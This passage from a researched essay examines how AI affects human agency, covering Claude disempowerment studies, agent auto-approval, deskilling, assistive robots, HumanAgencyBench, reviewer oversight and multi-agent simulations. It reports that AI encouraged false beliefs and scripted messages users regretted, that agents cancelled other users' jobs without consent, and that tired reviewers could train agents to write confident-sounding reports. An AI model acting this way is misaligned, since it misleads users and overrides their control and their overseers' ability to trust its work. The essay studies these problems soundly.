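The figure for software is low partly because the rating guide puts help with technical tasks in its lowest category for actions, so a user could hand over an entire program without raising the rate. The high figure for relationships is more informative. In those conversations, the AI typically wrote a message, and the user copied it, sent it and came back to ask what to say next. Some scripts specified how many hours to wait before replying. The AI had very little autonomy, since it acted only when asked and the user sent the messages, but it may still have taken over a part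 of the user's life that mattered to them.

### Regret, and what nobody counted

The table's percentages for actual harm amount to roughly 720 conversations about beliefs and 270 about actions. In one group of about 50, users had adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs with the AI's encouragement and then acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending accusing messages. Most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

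In another group of about 50, people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on. Many quickly regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people were disowning what they did, which is about the strongest evidence of a failure of authenticity that a transcript can provide. But some of them may have regretted the result, such as being blocked, more than the loss of their own voice.

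Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably minimums. The study examined each conversation separately, and people who regret taking an AI's advice may not go back to tell it. People may also not notice that their values have shifted, which could explain why the researchers found no cases of harm to value judgements. But the model could also have overcounted harm, because it had to decide from the transcript alone whether a user's beliefs were false. For example, it could have misjudged a user who correctly believed that an ex-partner was stalking them.

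The study didn't count conversations that increased people's agency, although Sharma and colleagues expect there are many. The best possible rating was "none", so a tenant who learned from Claude that her eviction was illegal, and fought it, would get the same rating as someone who asked for a soup recipe. Without a similar count of gains, the results can't show whether people gained or lost agency overall, or whether a rate of one in 1,300 is high or low.

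### Approval ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment and across different subjects, so the reason can't be only that people enjoy conversations about relationships more than conversations about code.

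Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had acted on false beliefs still gave more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users' judgements or actions had gone against their values, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases.

The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated an assistant that challenged them. But they suggest a problem for companies that train assistants on users' approval, and some researchers are developing training methods to correct for it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest changed the frequency of such answers little.

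In the same sample of rated interactions, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10%. Users brought up personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject explains only part of the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating it.

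The increase could even have come from Claude getting better at other things. Suppose 100 people each rate a conversation, 40 of them to complain about basic mistakes and 5 after a conversation with potential for disempowerment. If a better model prevents 30 of the complaints, the same 5 ratings make up about 7% of the remaining 70, up from 5% of the original 100. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and several may be true at once.

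### How much people let agents do

Records of AI agent use show more directly how much autonomy people grant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At the time, it asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

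Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked.

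This interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users keep as much control. Someone who has stopped approving each step can prevent an action only by interrupting, so some interruptions may replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes how little more often experienced users intervene, given how much more freedom they allow. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many beginners never use the agent that much, and those who do may have been readier to trust it from the start.

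People also watch agents less closely for reasons other than trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of people who work in software, participants' monitoring depended on how risky a task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how tired they were and how much time they had. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. An automatic-approval rate of 40% could therefore include experts who are exhausted as well as those who are confident.

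How much autonomy people gave the agent depended on more than what the models could do. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was steady across new model releases from Anthropic, so people's habits and the product's design probably contributed to it. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches.

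People seem to care much more about some of these decisions than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Users approved 97% of requests for particular actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Many of the approvals may have been careless, though most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

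This resembles Sally's arrangement with her tea robot, in which she sets the goal and the robot works out how to achieve it. Some users also appear to have gained options. By the study's strictest measure, people in software jobs succeeded in 34% of sessions that produced code, and people in other occupations in 29%. An accountant who couldn't write a program to check her accounts may now be able to get one.

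Knowledge of the task still made a difference. Sessions with apparent novices met the same strict standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, so the people who delegated most per instruction tended to be those who understood the work best. However, the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, using cues such as whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Users whose sessions were going well may have seemed more knowledgeable than they were, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

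The February figures on automatic approval predate a change to the product. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review of each action, instead of review by the user, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users can still choose manual approval, but because they now have to opt out of automated review, the share of sessions without manual approval is weaker evidence of how much autonomy they want to give the AI.

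### What people report about themselves

Surveys can cover things that transcripts don't record, such as how hard someone thought before accepting an answer. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in knowledge work. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with it, and reported whether they had thought critically and whether this took more or less effort than it would have without AI. They tended to report less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in themselves.

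This could mean that trust in AI makes people careless, or that people trust AI most with routine work that needs little thought, in which case they lose nothing by thinking less. Participants also said their thinking had shifted towards checking information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task. And self-reports are a weak measure of thinking. The Turkish students who learned less with GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, and people who stop examining an AI's answers may be equally unaware of it.

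*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and researchers at MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Defenders of delegation hope people will use the time they save this way, but these estimates are uncertain because it is hard to know how long the work would have taken without AI.

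About 41% of the same scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps with reading, coding and writing, but much less with laboratory experiments. A biologist with twenty promising ideas and the equipment to test three has more aims to choose from than before, but she can't act on most of them. Whether her agency has grown depends on whether the three she tests are better than those she would have tested without AI. The survey doesn't settle that. Codreanu and colleagues also found substantial demand for ways to check what AI produces.

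Scientists' chat records give some idea of who chooses the aims of research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a particular research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. They may have checked other answers in the library or at the bench, so the lack of a follow-up doesn't necessarily indicate blind trust.

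Fear of losing skills is widespread among health workers. The market research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 American doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*. Asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?", 77% of the doctors, 70% of the nurses and 68% of the patients said they were concerned. With samples this small, the difference between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance.

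The survey question didn't specify whose skills were at risk. Lenharo reports the result as doctors and nurses worrying about losing their own skills, but an experienced surgeon might have been thinking of her trainees. The word "deskilling" may also have suggested a worry that some respondents wouldn't have raised themselves. Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to hospitals, so it benefits if clinicians are wary of general-purpose chatbots. Despite the concern, the share of doctors who used AI at work at least once a week rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. The survey shows that the fear is common, but not whether it is justified, because nobody tested the respondents' skills.

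### Identical records, different abilities

Usage records have the same gap, as Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains. Let K₀ be what a person can do unaided before a period of using AI, and K₁ what she can do unaided afterwards. Whether she has gained or lost ability depends on the difference:

Change in ability = K₁ − K₀

A chat log records the task, how the person worked with the AI, and the result, but it contains neither quantity. The result can improve even when the person learns less, as it did for the Turkish students who used GPT Base.

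Suppose two people ask an AI for a program that merges two customer lists, and both accept the first version. One is a programmer who has written many such programs and wants to save ten minutes. The other is a trainee who was supposed to learn how to write one. Their records could be identical, although the programmer has probably lost nothing and the trainee has missed a lesson. Watching the trainee for longer wouldn't solve this problem, because if her instructions became more precise over six months, she might have learned to program or only how to ask the AI for programs.

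Fan argues that research on AI and skills seems to contradict itself because usage records come mostly from people applying skills they already have, whereas most controlled trials study people who are still learning. Fan compared Anthropic's data on AI use with the education that 670 American occupations require. The average measure of exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that need little preparation. This comparison is only between occupations, and a highly educated user may be a beginner at a given task. But it suggests that good news from usage records applies mainly to skilled workers and is little reassurance about students.

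A few websites, such as the programming contest sites that Yao studied, record both practice and unaided performance. Students use general-purpose chatbots far more widely, but these have no built-in tests, and matching their chat logs to school grades isn't enough to show AI's effect. Fan tried this with 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so Fan couldn't attribute the gap to AI.

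Fan therefore proposes testing students before they use a chatbot in an ordinary course, then, with their consent, analysing their conversations with it, and testing them again without AI, both immediately and after a delay. The follow-up tests would include new kinds of problem. In a further experiment, researchers would randomly assign whether the AI gave answers, gave hints, commented on the student's attempt or only evaluated it. The effects of ordinary use are probably smaller than those in short trials, so the study would need thousands of students. Teachers who grade the students would not see the data, since students might otherwise hide how they used the AI. Several AI companies offer learning modes that give hints instead of answers, but as of mid-2026 Fan had found no published test of whether people learn more with them.

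## Systems built to extend what users can do

Chatbot modes that give hints instead of answers are one attempt to build AI that leaves its users more capable. Assistive technology is a clearer test of whether a machine that does more by itself can add to human agency, because many of its users can't do the task at all without a machine and so have no unaided skill to lose. Formosa's example of Sally and her tea robot is a hypothetical case of this kind. Engineers have also run trials with real users, and in some trials they asked users how much control they felt they had.

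### Steering by brain signals

Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, built an AI copilot for a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands. Implanted interfaces work fairly well but require brain surgery. A cap on the scalp is safer, but it records noisy signals, so users struggle to steer accurately. The copilot uses a camera to infer which target the person is trying to reach and helps guide a cursor or robot arm there.

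UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test of a brain-computer interface with an AI copilot by three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. They first moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. The copilot roughly doubled the rate at which the unimpaired participants hit targets and nearly quadrupled the paralysed man's, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Participants then directed a robot arm to move four blocks to set places on a table. The paralysed man couldn't do this without the copilot, but with it he had a 93% success rate and finished in about six and a half minutes.

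The machine did more by itself, and the man could do something with the interface that he couldn't do before, which would be impossible if more capable AI necessarily reduced human agency. But the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the evidence comes from one patient and that the tasks didn't resemble daily life. The man was paralysed from the waist down and could presumably have moved the blocks by hand, so people with less movement than he had stand to gain the most. The researchers also chose where the blocks should go, whereas at home the copilot would have to infer aims that nobody had set in advance. Fernández says the AI helps "without taking control away from the user", but he is an outside expert, not a participant.

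### Faster, but not always preferred

Some wheelchair users own a robot arm that they steer with the chair's joystick. The arm can move in more ways than the joystick can, so the user has to keep switching modes. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* reports that, according to one expert user, picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes.

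In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a robotic arm that shares control with its user, with 12 people new to such arms. The user steered the arm towards an object until a camera on its wrist recognised a tag there and a circle appeared on a touchscreen. When the user tapped the circle, the arm did the delicate part, such as gripping a cup, by itself. Participants used it to fetch, fill and raise a cup, and on another visit to make popcorn in ten steps.

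Participants generally worked faster with the shared system, succeeded more often and reported significantly less workload than when they steered everything themselves. They always used the shared system first, so any benefit from practice should have favored manual control. Yet only six of the twelve preferred the shared system, while five preferred manual control and one had no preference.

One possible reason is that people want to feel that they are causing what happens, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured it in 24 people from the general population who steered a robot arm towards objects. Software that knew the target mixed its own command with the person's:

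Movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person has full control of the arm's direction, and at α = 1 the software does. If she pushes the joystick straight ahead while the shortest path to the can runs directly to the right, the arm moves about 18 degrees to the right of where she is pointing when α is 0.25, and about 72 degrees when α is 0.75. As the software contributed more, people performed better but their sense of agency weakened. According to one leading theory, people feel in control when an action has the result they expected, and an arm that veers from the direction they push the joystick breaks that expectation.

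*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* treats the tradeoff between a robot's autonomy and the user's feeling of control as fundamental to assistive robotics. But feeling in control is not the same as having agency. A woman who can now get herself a drink with a robot's help has gained agency, even if she felt more in control during her failed attempts. The feeling still matters, because she may give up a device she doesn't feel she controls, and some people value steering it themselves.

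Assistance doesn't always reduce people's sense of control. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes studies in which people felt more in control when they had assistance with a system that responded unpredictably. This effect may disappear when people already control the unassisted system well. That would fit the experience of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia in *SAPS* (2026), who was very experienced with robots. Software assistance made him 15.5% faster with a real robot arm and no less successful, but he reported a higher workload and preferred to steer the arm himself. By contrast, *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested a robot controlled by muscle signals and found that, by the last day, assisted control had become faster than unassisted control, with a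 similar workload and better usability ratings.

So a designer who maximises speed will disappoint some users, but maximising the feeling of control will leave others struggling for half an hour to handle a piece of fruit. Styler and colleagues' system partly avoids this choice by letting the user decide when the software takes over, though she has to put tags on her belongings. Alfrink (2025) argues in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy* that designers can't derive one solution from an abstract idea of autonomy and should negotiate with the people affected. The even split among the wheelchair users supports this approach.

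### Completing only the predictable part

Programmers have a milder version of the same problem. A coding assistant may suggest a long block of code that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, propose a training method called Empower, which teaches the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer faces a real choice. It works in four steps:

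1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the code before the cut and estimate how likely each following token (a short piece of text) was.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, until the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce the text up to that point and then stop.

In symbols, the chosen suggestion is the longest continuation for which

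−log₂ P(continuation | code so far) < η

A continuation meets this condition if its probability is above 2^(−η). With η = 0.32, for example, the threshold is about 80%.

Suppose a programmer wants to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. She has stored the numbers in a table called numMap and has just started writing a loop over the list. The finished program continues with `complement = target - nums[i]` and then `if complement in numMap`. The probabilities below are invented.

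| Next piece of the program | Probability of this piece | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| `complement` | 96% | 96% |
| `= target` | 98% | 94% |
| `- nums[i]` | 97% | 91% |
| `if` | 60% | 55% |

The first three pieces stay above 80% and the fourth doesn't, so the assistant learns to suggest only `complement = target - nums[i]`. The programmer then decides whether to look the number up, deal with duplicates first or do something else.

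The method relates to empowerment because predictable text carries little information, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. But unpredictability only sets an upper limit on that influence. Whether she calls a variable `complement` or `needed` may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. A more serious problem is that predictable choices can matter. If most programmers handle an error by ignoring it, the assistant will treat ignoring it as the obvious continuation, although this may be the decision that most needs a person's attention.

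Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with a language model playing the programmer. When Gemma 3 was the programmer, it solved 17% to 18% of the problems with each of three Empower assistants and at most about 10% with the alternatives. With a different model as the programmer, one of the three Empower assistants did only slightly better than its closest alternative, at 21.8% against 19.8%. The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning, but only the most favourable pairings in its results come close to that.

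They then had 18 people attempt a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, and again for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
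| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but people still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions. The trained assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and these were also shorter, so it offered only about a third as much text. Programmers therefore have to type more themselves, but most participants preferred this assistant.

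The study used a threshold of about 6%, looser than the one in the simulations. A run of twelve tokens that are each 80% likely would pass it, but so would a single token with a 10% chance, so suggestions could sometimes have continued past a real choice. Ellis and colleagues measured what people preferred and kept, so their results don't establish that people solved the problem sooner or understood their programs better. Both assistants used a small model that completes a few words at a time. It is unclear whether the same idea would work for an agent that writes a whole program, since the agent would have to recognise a real choice among thousands of lines.

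### Scoring how assistants treat users' agency

Most people use AI for questions that have no test cases. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure whether general-purpose assistants support users' agency in such conversations. It covers six behaviours and tests each with 500 user messages written by a language model.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average score |
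|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit such as money | Helping on the user's terms | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement | Pointing it out | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | Leaving it to the user | 39.2% |
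| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding questions and background | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the limits | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with ten points, and a second model, OpenAI's o3, deducts points for specified faults. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding why a measure of fit kept falling, "without directly explaining it". Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied with questions and a small experiment to try, and kept all ten points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero, the minimum. o3 deducted seven points for giving the solution, five for requiring no thought from the student, four for asking no guiding questions and two for offering no direction for further learning.

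To check the scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The model's scores agreed moderately with the average human score, and more closely than individual people agreed with one another. This shows that the model applied the rules much as people would, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. People may reasonably disagree about some of them. For example, a user who wholeheartedly wants an assistant to choose between two jobs for her is acting autonomously by Frankfurt's standard when she asks it to, but the assistant loses points if it does.

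Some of the six behaviours require an assistant to do what the user wants, and others require it to resist. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, did relatively well at the first kind but worse than any other developer's models at deferring decisions and maintaining boundaries. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the most likely to steer users away from their unusual values. A single total would hide these differences, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage people from using the benchmark as a ranking.

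The results give little support to the idea that more capable models are either better or worse for agency. The newest models scored 62% to 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But Claude's score for maintaining boundaries fell from about 90% in version 3.5 to between 12% and 24% in version 4. Developers' training choices probably explain such reversals better than capability does.

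The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. Each test was a single message, but people come to depend on an assistant over many conversations. The benchmark also measures only how assistants behave, so Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials to find out whether the behaviours help users. Most of the behaviours have drawbacks. An experienced user who left out a detail on purpose may find a clarifying question a waste of time, and a lonely user may prefer an assistant that agrees to be her friend.

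### An assistant that questions its user

Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in a keynote lecture that AI should ask what users want and also whether they have good reasons for wanting it. He uses "agency" to mean acting effectively towards one's goals, and "autonomy" to mean making judgements that are really one's own. People who refuse to use AI may become less effective than those who use it. Users become more productive as they hand over more of their thinking, but eventually they have switched on what he calls "autocomplete for life" and the judgements are no longer theirs.

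His solution is to model AI on a good philosophical discussion. A friend's questions may change someone's mind, but the new view is still their own because they reached it by thinking it through. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants to leave her job to open a café. An assistant built on this model might ask what she expects to enjoy about running a café, and whether she would still want to run one if it made no money for two years. It wouldn't recommend for or against the plan.

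Questions can also manipulate. The same assistant could ask only about the risks, and she would come away believing she had talked herself out of it. Koralus accepts this. He thinks no fixed sequence of questions distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist, who argues to win, and that the difference is whether the questioner is seeking the truth. He reverses the tradeoff claim by suggesting that, since only something with considerable autonomy can seek the truth, "Maybe AI needs some autonomy to be able to keep ours."

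The suggestion is hard to test because, if the difference lies in the questioner's aim, a transcript can't show it, and neither users nor regulators can see a model's aims directly. Seeking the truth is also a different kind of autonomy from acting without a person's input. An assistant that only replies to messages could have the first kind without much of the second.

Researchers could still test the effects by randomly assigning people who face a real decision to an assistant that asks questions or one that gives advice, then later showing them the whole conversation and what the assistant left out. By Christman's standard, the questions protected autonomy if people still stood by their decision. The lecture proposes the idea but doesn't report a trial. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with a maths tutor that gave Turkish students hints, but that experiment measured competence,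 not whether the students' values were their own. Even if asking questions works, it takes longer than giving an answer, and users' ratings of Claude suggest that many people like being agreed with.

### One engineer and half a million lines

A system can also extend what people can do by taking over nearly all the work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. His "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A rewrite of this size would once have needed a team, but with Claude one person achieved it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product, and one success can't show how often such projects fail.

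The engineer can't have checked the result in the ordinary way, by reading it all. The work averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. If the new code was about as long as the old, reading it at one line per second would have taken more than 13 hours a day.

Supervising the project therefore required other kinds of understanding. The engineer had to know what Bun was supposed to do, and whether its tests would catch a version that did something else. This is unusually easy to check in a translation, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Someone who asks for an entirely new program has no such standard. Knowing where a translation between these languages is likely to go wrong also helps. For example, Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes in handling memory, but programmers can switch off some of its checks by marking code as "unsafe". A supervisor who didn't know this might assume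 that any code that compiles is free of those mistakes.

Developers exercise much of this control before any code exists. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they begin to oversee an agent before they prompt it, through its settings and standing instructions, and continue by planning the work with it. But these methods have weaknesses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts were especially likely to rely too much on an agent when working just outside their own field, such as in a new programming language.

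The speed may also cause problems later. Programmers who write code by hand learn how its parts fit together, and they use that knowledge when something breaks. After a rewrite like this one, people have to maintain new code that no person wrote. They can ask an AI to explain it, but they still need to be able to tell whether the explanation is right.

### Keeping reviewers skilled

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI can weaken the abilities it requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for emergencies that require taking over. They put this strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The colonoscopy studies from Poland and Norway show a less consistent effect, but the precautions Mitchell and colleagues propose would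 make sense even if the risk were only moderate.

| Proposal | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Slower work during practice |
| Committing first | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's | Extra effort, even on easy cases |
| Planted errors | The employer adds known mistakes to the AI's output and counts how many reviewers catch | Time spent on false problems, and closer surveillance |
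| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Nobody supervises for too long at a stretch | More staff and more handovers |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work | A second person on each project |

The last proposal would bar the engineer who runs a project from approving the result. Other proposals save effort, for example by having an agent ask for fewer approvals and present related changes together, so that the reviewer can judge them as a whole.

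The paper doesn't report a trial of this package, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Interfaces that make people think first have had mixed results. Unaided practice may not be enough to prevent deskilling. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days, yet their detection rate fell, possibly because of the AI. Practice with feedback might work better, since the doctors weren't doing this work as training and nobody told them how they were performing.

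Planted errors can be used to estimate the share of an AI's mistakes that a reviewer catches, which employers rarely know. Human review improves on a very accurate AI only if this share is high. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Even then, the estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such data to judge staff, and that people who know what is being measured may try to raise their scores instead of reviewing more carefully.

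Poor review could also affect the AI. If a company trains its agent on approvals as a sign of success, a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent will teach the agent to write fluent summaries. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. This idea is new and still needs testing.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) examines a problem with these precautions: employers have to pay for them now but benefit only when the AI fails, which should happen less often as it improves. About three quarters of Google's new code is written by AI and approved by engineers, so reviewers' skill already matters a great deal there. An employer that lets this skill decline may also lose staff, because a job that hands most of its work to AI teaches people little, which gives those who can leave a reason to do so. Shell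 requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it. This takes longer than typing the problem straight into a chatbot, but it gives them practice at deciding what the problem is.

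## Effects on groups and whole societies

A person can keep her skills, gain useful tools and still lose influence, because her influence also depends on what everyone else does with the same tools. For example, a job applicant who uses AI to send 200 applications instead of ten improves her chances. If every applicant does the same, nobody's chances improve, and employers may stop reading applications. An experiment that gives AI to one person at a time can't detect this kind of loss.

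### When everyone has an agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four situations in which several users needed the same limited resource. Researchers shared a budget for AI computing, programmers shared a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's full calendar, and groups shared a food order or a travel booking. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table shows how two Claude models did in three of the situations.

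| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

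With group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. On the computing budget, separate Opus 5 agents did about as well as a single Sonnet 5 agent, so the choice between single and separate agents mattered roughly as much as the choice of model.

When teams of separate agents sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. In the group orders, agents often paid too early. The special request had nearly always been sent by then, but the paying agent had read it in only 47% to 67% of cases.

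GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A good result for the group can therefore hide one member's loss of control, much like the bystander's loss in the gridworld models.

Better rules solved much of the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents, among other things, not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the single agent. Blocking payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the group orders and bookings that Opus 5 agents had failed, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

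The researchers designed every scenario so that users' requests would conflict. No real people took part, and real users might phone one another or overrule their agents. The simulations can isolate the effect of the arrangement because the model stays the same, but they can't show how often real groups suffer this way.

### Good advice and shared knowledge

People may also lose shared knowledge even when their AI agents don't compete with one another. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug might explain the solution on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she saves an afternoon, but nobody else learns from it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this effect mathematically.

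In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how much risk one can bear. People who make an effort to learn find out about their own circumstances. As a by-product, they add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they get no reward for this. The AI gives personal advice. If X is the precision of the shared knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about her own case, then

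Y = what she knew already + what she learns by effort + accuracy of the AI's advice

In the simplest version, her payoff is

Payoff = P(X) × P(Y) − cost of effort

where P is the chance that an estimate of that precision is close enough to the truth. Because the model multiplies the two chances, effort is worth more when shared knowledge is good. It is worth less when the AI's advice is good, since Y is already high. She therefore makes less effort as the AI improves, and at that moment she is better off for it.

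But shared knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it:

1 / next X = 1 / (X + new contributions) + rate of change in the world

Suppose the rate of change is 0.5, the stock is 1 and people contribute 1 in each period. The next period's stock is then 1 / (1/(1 + 1) + 0.5) = 1, so the stock stays the same. If AI halves the contributions, the stock gradually falls to about 0.78. These numbers are invented, and they understate the loss, because a smaller stock makes learning less worthwhile and contributions fall again.

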